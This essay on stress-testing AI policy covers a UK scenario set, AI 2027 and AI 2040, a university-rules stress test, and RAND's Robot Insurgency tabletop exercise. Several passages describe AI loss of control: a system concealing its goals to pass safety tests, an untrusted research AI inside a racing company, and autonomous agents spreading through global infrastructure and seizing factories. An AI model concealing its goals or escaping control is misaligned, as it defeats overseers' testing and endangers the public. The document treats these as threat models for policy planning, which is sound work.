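All five scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do. If one already contained a British testing law, the minister couldn't tell what her own draft would add. The office conceded in 2023 that a government doing nothing until 2030 is implausible, but proposals have to be tested against a baseline. Other governments do act in the scenarios, often in ways that limit what Britain can achieve.

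The office also declines to say how likely each scenario is, because it regards the question as deeply uncertain. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future could mix several of them or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The office's key findings still include some forecasts. For example, it expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI. That doesn't happen in the Open Frontier scenario, so a reader could fairly infer that the office thinks that scenario is less likely than the others.

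Scenario sets like this go out of date quickly. The office uses evidence from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length was about 12 hours in February 2026, and the office's evidence suggests it doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate it would reach a working month in about the middle of 2028. If the doubling time were half as long, it would get there in the spring of 2027, and the office mentions early signs of AI doing weeks-long tasks. Completing half of a set of tidy software tasks is a long way from doing a whole job. But the office's picture of 2030 includes AI doing month-long tasks in fields such as software if progress merely continues, so the minister should check which trajectory AI progress is following before she uses the set.

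### The draft rule in five futures

To stress test a policy, officials consider how it would fare in each scenario. They ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. The minister's rule, with its safety tests and open-weight restrictions, works better in some scenarios than in others.

The proposed restriction would be easiest to run in Slow Burn, but it would achieve least there because defences mostly keep up with attacks without it. Open Frontier is the scenario closest to the hospital attack, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight model and criminal groups attack often. But Chinese models have become the default outside the United States and Europe, and Western regulators have little power over the companies that make them. British firms that obeyed the restriction would lose access to cheap models, while criminals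 would keep downloading them from abroad.

The rule works best in Augmented Growth, since allies there share safety standards and one set of tests could serve several countries. In Transformation Economy, a company that dislikes the tests can threaten to withhold its model from a country that can't do without it. The main harm in that scenario is unemployment, which the rule doesn't address. In Take-Off, the public gets models about six months behind the frontier, so tests before public release would come after the most advanced systems were already in use in critical services abroad. A system that conceals its goals might also pass the tests.

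Going through all five scenarios suggests some changes. The tests depend heavily on foreign companies and governments, so the minister might do more good by negotiating early access for British testers than by adding requirements to the rule. Training hospital staff to work without computers would help somewhat in every scenario. The office also recommends trying shocks, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. For example, safety checks might fail because nobody can evaluate a very general system in every use. The draft rule depends on those checks.

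The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because it judged that the important question for the health service was how to use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It extended each scenario further into the future and looked at the effects on patients, staff, equity and the care system. Then it interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check whether the results were credible. Keeping only these three scenarios is reasonable for planning a health service, but it leaves out Open Frontier, in which attacks using open-weight models are at their worst. Such models still help attackers in Transformation Economy, but a hospital security manager who received only the three scenarios would see less of the danger.

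### One detailed story

A varied set of scenarios helps analysts catch a measure that works in only one kind of future. The British scenarios are varied in this way, as are the five in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. Analysts can also use computers to test a measure in thousands of futures. Scenario sets are less good at showing the moment when a measure fails, because each narrative mostly describes how things stand at the end.

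In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed one story in detail. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw away the finished draft and wrote it again. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays close behind. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, whereas the British office says its scenarios are not predictions.

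A scenario with dates lets the minister see when her rule would apply. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses its most dangerous system inside the company before it sells anything comparable. The draft rule requires tests before release, so OpenBrain could comply without anyone outside the company having tested that system. Officials could miss this if the scenario said only that "AI systems" in 2030 are powerful and poorly controlled.

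The weakness of *AI 2027* is that it follows only one path until its endings divide. Its title also caused trouble. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 15 percent chance and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive after it. A minister who took the title as a deadline would be planning for a date that the forecasters thought was more likely to be too early than too late.

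### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Readers seldom do this calculation, so when every step seems likely, the whole story does too. Adding detail makes the story more convincing but less probable.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same error among professionals. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was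 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the combined outcome seem more likely.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. John Carroll reported in 1978 that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated a Carter victory as more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that the effect depends on how easy the event is to imagine. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were vague or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. For the same reason, an official who can easily picture a hospital without computers but struggles to picture a self-copying AI agent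 may underestimate how likely the agent is.

Writing several scenarios may not cancel the effect. Philip Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for two decades and had some of the experts work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the exercise raised their estimates for many different futures at once, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. In an invented example, an expert's estimates might rise from 20, 30 and 50 percent to 35, 45 and 60. The effect was stronger among flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, apparently because they could see some merit in every story.

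The available remedies are all partial. Officials can write down their estimates before reading the scenarios and compare them with their estimates afterwards. They can define outcomes that exclude one another and make the probabilities add up to 100%. The five British scenarios overlap, so they can't be used this way, but the three rates of progress behind them (slowed, continued or greatly accelerated) are close enough to mutually exclusive. Officials can also estimate the probability of each step in a scenario, given the steps before it, and multiply the results.

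As with reactor failures, though, the steps are seldom independent. If the first is 80 percent likely and each one makes the next 95 percent likely, the whole story has a chance of about 50 percent rather than 11 percent. Even when one story is unlikely, its outcome may still be likely. Criminals can shut down a hospital in many ways, and the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance of any particular one.

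### Asking what happens next

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, proposed using detailed stories to check policies in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The writer first tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what others are doing. If a company in the story passes up an obvious advantage, the writer has to give a reason or change the story. Colleagues can then look for flaws in the story by asking questions, such as what happens if a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

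Some proposals turn out to lack substance. A call for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI is hard to object to, but its supporter may not be able to say who would build what. Other proposals rest on a poor analogy. Retraining helped when machines took over particular jobs, but AI that can do all office work may soon learn the jobs that people retrain for. The goal of beating China to AGI doesn't specify what America should do after it wins. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead.

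Writing a scenario changed the organisation's own plans. In its story, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a system that programs better than any human. Each country would have good reason to cheat, so the agreement needed a way to check what the other was doing, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The writers added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it. They also moved verification up their list of things governments should do now. People arguing for a pause in general terms could have gone much longer without noticing that the technology was missing.

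Their example of a policy that fails is strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm caused by their models even if they had been careful. In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain doesn't know whether it can trust the system that makes its research 50 times faster, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain risks losing control if it carries on and losing its lead if it stops. The prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier on, but the story's outcome doesn't depend on those releases.

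A defender of liability can reply that this is the wrong scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing a model, then courts, victims and developers will still be there afterwards, and the threat of damages gives developers a reason to take care beforehand. The defender can also say that liability was meant to deal with only part of the problem, not to stop a race between superpowers. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies, but asks the defender to describe a future in which liability matters, and to say how likely that future is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to reach it.

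They would hardly have to adjust them for the hospital attack. Liability does well in a future that many of the minister's advisers already expect, though a court would still have to decide whether a developer is responsible after criminals have altered its open-weight model. The result of the test therefore depends on the story. The AI Futures Project tested liability against its own story about the danger it worries about most, and a supporter of liability would naturally pick a different one. But the method makes both say which future they have in mind, which is easier to argue about than whether liability is "enough".

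The equilibrium question can also mislead. One reader objected in a comment on the post that governments often act out of pride or on a whim, citing tariffs. The AI Futures Project had partly allowed for this by letting actors fail to pursue their interests if the writer states the reason. That helps with well-known habits, but not with a leader's sudden change of mind. In the organisation's tabletop exercise, players supply the incentives, so they don't all come from one author. The organisation acknowledges that writing a story can make its author too confident in it, and recommends policies that would also work in other futures.

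### A plan tested by the people who wrote it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the long scenario it had been working on. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and delay it until 2040. The organisation recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it. However, it presents what happens after the plan's adoption as a prediction, and says it is putting its own policies through scenario scrutiny.

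Plan A's writers tested it thoroughly against cheating by other countries. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they expect both sides to cheat as much as they can. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, so the writers estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them. They calculate that a government using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to build a dangerously superior AI in secret. This puts a time limit on the deal, which is one reason the plan doesn't simply halt AI. Arms control agreements have also tended to break down within a few decades or sooner.

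Alexander says that in the scenario the United States makes good choices "by narrative fiat" while everyone else acts as their incentives suggest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. He reports that the writers individually give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years.

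Part of the objection applies to every policy test. When the minister asks what her rule would do, she also assumes that Parliament passes it, and a low chance of adoption doesn't make a policy bad. But Plan A assumes a long series of decisions rather than one. American governments have to stick to the deal through several elections, share new wealth with people whose jobs disappear, and hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for years while rivals tempt them to go further. Alexander grants that readers may doubt the political will for this. The writers answer that trustworthy AI forecasters will help voters and politicians choose well, which adds another assumption. So Plan A applies the method to Chinese cheating and to the technology, but not to the government that has to act first.

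Its detail did give critics specific points to criticize. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of open problems published the day after the scenario, discusses an objection from Tom Davidson. Under the plan, countries keep building computing capacity that they are not allowed to use to advance AI. If the deal broke down, they could use all of it for that purpose at once, and the race might resume at a faster pace than before. Larsen suggests a version that limits the number of chips instead. He also says that the plan depends partly on governments eventually agreeing on whether they can prevent the theft of AI models, and that American domestic politics is outside the team's expertise.

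Larsen complains that nobody has publicly worked out any rival to Plan A in as much depth, including an indefinite halt, arms control for chips and a single international laboratory. He has a point, because a vague plan has fewer visible faults than a detailed one. Until someone works out the rivals in the same detail, Plan A's known problems are a poor reason to prefer them. Its detail is also no evidence that it is better.

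### Finding where existing rules give out

The same approach works on rules already in force. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia would produce a decision when somebody used AI in an unfamiliar way. The documents covered matters such as assessment, privacy, research ethics and appeals. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July, before judging any cases. Fixing these first prevents a researcher from adjusting the test after seeing the results.

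The 15 scenarios fell into five groups, each of which went through three levels of AI capability. At the first level, augmentation, a person stays in control and AI helps, for instance by assisting a student during a lecture. At the second, delegation, AI carries out a limited task under a person's instructions, such as attending the class in the student's place. At the third, autonomous substitution, AI has standing authority to act with little review and might represent the student in an appeal.

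Poudyal tested the documents of five universities against 15 scenarios, which made 75 cases. He scored each case from 0 to 3 on six questions, including whether the documents covered the situation, who could decide, what an affected person should do next and what protected their rights. He didn't add up the scores, because a good statement of principle doesn't help a student if nobody has the authority to decide. A case passed if the documents gave a complete answer, or if they named someone to decide and set out criteria, a procedure and a way to challenge the result.

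| Level of AI capability | Cases with a usable route to a decision |
|---|---|
| Augmentation | 16 of 25 |
| Delegation | 4 of 25 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 of 25 |

The rules worked best on assessment cases, where universities have years of practice in deciding who wrote an essay. All four passes at the delegation level were assessment cases. The rules never directly contradicted one another, and in every case they mentioned somebody responsible. But in 50 of the 75 cases they did so only in general terms, without enough criteria or procedure for that person to reach a decision. For example, a student might learn that the faculty was responsible but not how it would decide.

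The zero at the top level is less damning than it looks. Few universities have written rules for an AI system that argues a student's appeal. Poudyal did not count silence as a ban, although in practice a committee might refuse. He looked only at public documents and did all the scoring himself. In 30 cases the lack of properly defined authority was the only serious failure, so the results depend heavily on how he scored that item. The weak authority at the lower levels is the more useful finding, because universities already face those cases and can fix many of them with a few clauses.

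The minister's officials could copy the design. They would collect the draft rule, the cyber security law and the hospitals' emergency plans, and keep those texts unchanged once the exercise starts. At the lowest level, criminals would use AI to write convincing emails to hospital staff. At the next, they would tell an AI agent to break into the network, and at the top an agent would spread from one hospital to another with nobody directing it. For each level, officials would check whether the documents name a person who can order hospitals to disconnect, and whether they state the grounds for such an order and what happens if a hospital refuses. Staff might still improvise a sensible response to situations the documents don't cover, but officials can only find out by watching them try.

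## Designing and running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, officials give people a case that no document covers and see how they handle it. The exercise needs little more than a room, a story and the right people, but what the organisers can learn depends on how they choose each of these. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is a useful example because it deals with loss of control and RAND has published how it worked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs held over two months from spring 2025. In each one, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They had two hours to respond to a deadly cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled.

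### Fixing the question

RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. It therefore wanted to learn from the players which issues they struggled to judge, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks needed to be written.

Those are broad questions. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* says that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. The minister could ask broadly what her officials would need if an AI agent spread through hospital networks, or more narrowly who would order the hospitals to disconnect, and on what evidence. The narrower question suits a ministry that already has a draft plan to test. RAND had no such plan, so starting broadly made sense.

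Discussion in a tabletop exercise can't answer some questions, such as how long an intensive care ward can run without its network. Nurses and engineers have to test that in practice. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) catalogue the ways professional military games fail, starting with objectives that no game could meet. They also warn that sponsors often have unstated aims, such as winning support for a doctrine. A ministry that wants Parliament to pass its draft rule has such an aim. Its officials can partly guard against its influence by writing down, before the exercise begins, what result would count against the rule.

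### Choosing a format

Robot Insurgency is a discussion among people on the same side, and nobody plays China or the AI agents. RAND took the format from its "Day After" exercises on nuclear weapons, in which groups of 6 to 12 people wrote the president a memo of advice at each of three points in time. The first was the day of a crisis, and the second was the day after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The third went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, when a different policy might still have helped.

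Millot and colleagues had considered several other methods for that study. Interviews would have taken too long, and a review of published work would have covered only the people who publish. A survey would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were. They also rejected a game between two opposed teams, because each game might unfold differently and they couldn't then compare the groups. Running it would also have kept the researchers too busy to watch the players.

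In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, opposed teams can surprise each other in ways the organisers did not plan. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree" that shows which advances lead to which. All the teams commit before they know what the others have done, and they can keep their moves secret. A team may therefore discover near the end that a rival stole its AI model several turns earlier, which in a discussion would happen only if the organisers had written it into the story.

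This design suits a crisis caused by criminals or a foreign state, since people with relevant experience can play them. It works less well for a rogue AI agent, because nobody knows how one would behave. The player would have to invent its aims as well as its moves, and the other players would mostly be responding to what that person imagined.

Opposing teams also need someone to decide what happens when their plans conflict. Fixed rules treat every group alike and let players see why they lost. But writing the rules requires data, which barely exist for AI crises, and players learn to exploit the rules. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who noticed that a computerised training game switched from two-minute to 30-second turns when missiles were approaching. He kept his radar off until the turns got shorter, then switched it on and shot the missiles down.

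Free judgement lets an umpire deal with moves that the rules don't cover, but it also makes the umpire's beliefs about the world part of the result. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that when a problem is novel and there is little experience or data, umpires become dominant players instead of impartial controllers. *Intelligence Rising* relies heavily on free judgement, together with dice and with scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, since the three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote up its lessons. Organisers who use free judgement should at least record every ruling and the reason for it, so that analysts can see which results depended on the umpire.

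In Robot Insurgency, RAND avoided the problem by writing both turns in advance. The crisis gets worse in the second turn whatever the players decided in the first. That makes the runs easier to compare, but no group finds out whether its response would have worked.

The last choice of format is between one long game and many short ones. A full-scale war game can last a week or more and take a year to prepare, but it shows in much finer detail how events interact. RAND's exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players, so busy officials can fit it in and RAND can repeat it with different people. Girven, writing for the RAND centre behind the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. But the games average 12 or 13 players, so each player would have less than ten minutes to speak even if explaining the crisis took no time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest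 using short games to find the questions that deserve a longer one, which seems the best use of both.

### Choosing the players

Officials know what their departments can legally do, what they would refuse to do and how long it would take. Analysts are easier to recruit and may know more about AI. RAND wanted both. It first invited current and former officials from offices that worked on AI policy, then extended the search to agencies with national security duties and asked the people it had invited to recommend others. It ended up with 50 players, 33 of whom were analysts:

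| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The groups differed a great deal. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, most of them junior, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

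Players don't need to have held the job they are playing, but they can have too little experience for the role. Weuve and colleagues think that a former ambassador could play the president in a game about reorganising NATO, but that a junior naval officer probably could not. People who play roles above their experience tend to focus on the details they know. Organisers can help by giving them the information and options that a real office-holder's staff would supply. RAND, for example, gave its players courses of action from their fictional staffs.

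Players may also become cautious if their boss is in the room or if they expect to be named in a report, which is why most professional military games promise not to attribute remarks to anyone. For a hospital exercise, the minister would want a manager who might refuse an order to disconnect, and it would help to keep that manager's superiors out of the room.

### Writing the scenario and its turn for the worse

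Before its 1995 exercise on attacks through computer networks, RAND drafted four possible crises, set in the Persian Gulf, the Taiwan Strait, Russia and Mexico. Molander and colleagues compared the two most promising on criteria such as familiarity to the players, the number of issues covered and how far the threat of nuclear war would overshadow everything else. They chose the Gulf, partly because senior players already knew the region and could concentrate on the unfamiliar kind of attack. They tried the exercise on RAND staff in February 1995, then on outside experts, and finally, in May, on four-star officers and chief executives. Trying an exercise on colleagues first takes little effort and reveals missing information before a minister spends two hours on it.

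The first turn of Robot Insurgency begins with intelligence reports of a massive cyberattack on computer-controlled equipment, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems around the world, and are taking control of factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

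Not naming the culprit in the first turn was a good choice because a real committee probably wouldn't know either. A scenario needs enough information for players to make a realistic decision, but not so much that they are more certain than real decision-makers would be. It also has to continue long enough for players to face the consequences of their decisions. In a military game that ends too early, players can "win" by starting a global war.

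Organisers must also choose a date for the scenario. RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today, so players can use real agencies and laws. With a more distant date, players are not bound by current policy, but they have to imagine the institutions as well as the AI. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* wanted to reach very advanced AI while the world's politics stayed recognisable, so they made progress in the game faster than they expected it to be. To their surprise, the faster rate proved more accurate. A near date, however, soon passes. RAND's summary of Robot Insurgency puts the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who uses the scenario now has to update it, including its assumptions about AI.

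### Briefing and play

At the start of each turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. A facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. RAND asks for only light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary should look after the Treasury's interests, but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. That is sensible, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. They also found that people were often more attentive and inventive when they met in person than online.

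In every run of Robot Insurgency, the players spent much of the first turn discussing who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a mistaken guess could rule out the response it needed.

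The players therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening cyber defences around essential infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They regarded these as no-regret measures, although isolating a data centre harms everyone who relies on it.

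Fear of further attacks pushed the players towards more aggressive action. All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but doubted that the government could do it. In the second turn, every group wanted a way to attack the agents, and suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics across an area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that the government would need to coordinate any response. Some players wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

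### Working backwards to prevention

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first responses. In some of RAND's AI exercises, the players then go back to a time before the crisis and consider what could have prevented it or limited the damage. Planners call this backcasting, and it corresponds to "the day before" in the original format.

The main argument for including this step is that players have just found out what they lacked. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups used it to discuss building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines. Some players thought the switches would have to be physical, since an agent that controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch. Others raised security and civil rights concerns, and doubted that the government could get so many manufacturers, some of them abroad, to cooperate. Specific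 objections like these are more useful to a lawmaker than a general wish for better control.

Backcasting takes time, which is scarce in a two-hour exercise, and it encourages people to focus on preventing the crisis they have just played through. Britain's pandemic planners prepared too narrowly for influenza, and players who have spent an afternoon responding to a robot attack may make the same mistake with that threat. The facilitator can counter this by asking which of the proposed measures would also have helped if someone else had caused the crisis.

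### Turning notes into findings

A notetaker records the discussion in each run, including needs the players imply but don't state. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then sort the notes from all the runs under three headings. A "key issue" is a judgement the players' decisions depended on, and a "capability" is something they wanted to be able to do. The third heading covers playbooks they wished they had.

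For example, the argument over who launched the attack became a key issue, and the analysts derived a capability from it, the means to study an AI agent quickly and trace its origin or owner. Every group also wanted international help in the second turn, which led to a capability (a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI) and a playbook for setting up diplomatic cooperation quickly. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. The playbooks cover messages to the public, diplomacy, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, continuing AI research during a cyberattack, and rules for confronting new kinds of threat.

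This sorting makes the results easy to use, since each item suggests something a government could study, buy or write. It also depends heavily on the analysts' interpretation. The players did not vote on the list, and an analyst who expects to hear about attribution (working out who carried out an attack) will find it implied in more places than one who doesn't.

A careful debrief can correct some of this. Weuve and colleagues quote one co-author's estimate that 90 percent of a game's data is in the players' heads, and that organisers lose whatever they don't collect immediately. The figure is a rule of thumb, but collecting the data immediately is sound advice. Before the group talks, organisers can have each player write down what they recommended, why, and what would have changed their mind. This also preserves the views of people who kept quiet. The answers still only record how people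 reasoned about one story, so Weuve and colleagues say that a game produces "issues raised" and not lessons learned. On that view, an after-action report should never conclude that a game validated a policy.

### Comparing runs

A single run shows what one group did, and an unusually persuasive player can change its course. Repeating the exercise helps separate how most people respond to the scenario from what a particular group happened to discuss. Smith and colleagues usually state how many groups raised a point. All four groups wanted to shut down specific machines, but only two discussed how the public would react. The report doesn't identify those two, so a reader can't tell whether officials were more concerned about public reaction than analysts were. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is reasonable, but it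 makes the differences between groups harder to interpret.

The 50 players also provide less evidence than 50 separate interviews would, because people in one room influence one another. In that respect there were only four observations, one per run. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later exercise in the series, about an AI-generated virus, which had ten runs with 119 players. More runs make it less likely that a whole school of thought is missing, but they don't make the players a random sample. Millot and colleagues claimed no statistical weight even for a study with more than 200 participants.

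RAND's plans for future runs would allow a more informative comparison. Some players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or might face the same attack in a country that had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Others might criticise a finished playbook. If several similar groups played each version and only one thing differed between versions, RAND could begin to distinguish the capabilities that change players' decisions from those that players only ask for.

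### Checking the exercise for faults

If a scenario permits only one sensible answer, every group chooses it and the organisers learn nothing about how people choose. Organisers can often spot this fault in a trial run, when the facilitator keeps having to explain why players' unexpected proposals are impossible. The first turn of Robot Insurgency avoids it, since players could defend several incompatible responses. The second turn leaves them less room. The agents have already spread everywhere and answer no messages, so players can no longer contain them early or negotiate with them. Many players said that an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that was largely because the scenario's writers had let the agents spread so far. If the agents had reached only three data centres, the players would have had to decide how much disruption to accept to stop them.

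Players who lack the necessary authority or knowledge tend to discuss familiar subjects instead, or to leave the hard part to "industry" or an unnamed agency. When the Robot Insurgency groups had to decide which infrastructure to disconnect, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. Real committee members might well do the same, so this could reflect a real weakness in government rather than a fault in the exercise. RAND drew its players from government, universities and research organisations. The absence of companies is harder to defend, because much of what the players wanted to do depended on AI developers and on the firms that make or run the machines. Someone from a power company, for example, could have explained what a partial shutdown would involve. RAND's 1995 exercise had included senior executives from information-systems companies.

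A facilitator can steer a group without meaning to, by choosing which option to discuss first or by moving on when an argument becomes awkward. Playing the National Security Advisor gives the facilitator a realistic reason to run the meeting, but also a lot of influence over players who have had no time to prepare. The courses of action suggested by the players' fictional staffs also steer the discussion. Smith and colleagues don't record how the facilitators intervened, so outsiders can't judge how much their interventions mattered. A notetaker could mark which ideas came from the facilitator or the staffs' suggestions, and organisers could use different facilitators for different runs.

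The most serious fault in Robot Insurgency is that some of its findings restate its premises. RAND left the attacker's identity out of the first turn and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty, so they were almost certain to conclude that identifying the attacker was important. It also asked which capabilities and playbooks they lacked, and a group facing rogue agents in the world's factories was unlikely to say that existing plans were enough. The research team says it deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the exercise gives no evidence of how likely that is.

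The conflict between the possible responses is a more substantial finding. The scenario didn't say who was responsible, and the players had to work out that China might be an enemy under one explanation and an indispensable partner under another. Their reasoning depends on real American interests and alliances, so a planner can check it without finding the robot scenario plausible. The players' doubts about shutting down particular machines are also worth following up. Officials can do this without another exercise by asking the agencies and companies concerned which systems they can switch off, how quickly, and on whose order.

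## What AI exercises have found and how far to trust them

Robot Insurgency is one of several AI exercises with published results. In others, officials, analysts and students have responded to scenarios involving AI races, AI-generated viruses and criminals misusing a government-backed model. A ministry that has never run an exercise can learn from these. Their results agree on several points that affect the minister's draft rule, but support opposite policies on some of the largest questions. To judge how far to trust them, the minister needs to know who played and who chose the scenarios.

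### The main exercises

Intelligence Rising, the game in which opposing teams play governments and companies, has the longest record. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams stole AI models or research secrets in game after game. Company teams told governments how much safety mattered, then tended to neglect it until the end. Government teams usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next one. A side that fell behind in the race sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait over safety concerns, and no team ever did.

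*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND "Day After" exercise in which players learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players wanted to know whether either claim was believable and how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. They often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to classified data.

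Players in Viral Uplift faced a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report that players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their top needs. Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise. Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026) describes another, in which players acted as business and civil society leaders.

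RAND has also used its exercises to study what people outside government could do. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combine observations from five exercises with interviews and a literature review. They conclude that companies, insurers, investors and unions can reduce some risks before governments act. For example, a small firm could list its uses of AI, make a named executive responsible for them, and set out how a person can override the system. This is sensible advice, but the mix of sources makes it hard to tell how much came from the players.

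RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to run "Day After" exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyber attacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much. This is close to the minister's own hospital scenario.

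The Canadian government's exercise was a one-day workshop that the Privy Council Office ran in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota say governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Their recommendations include preventing anyone from building either until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

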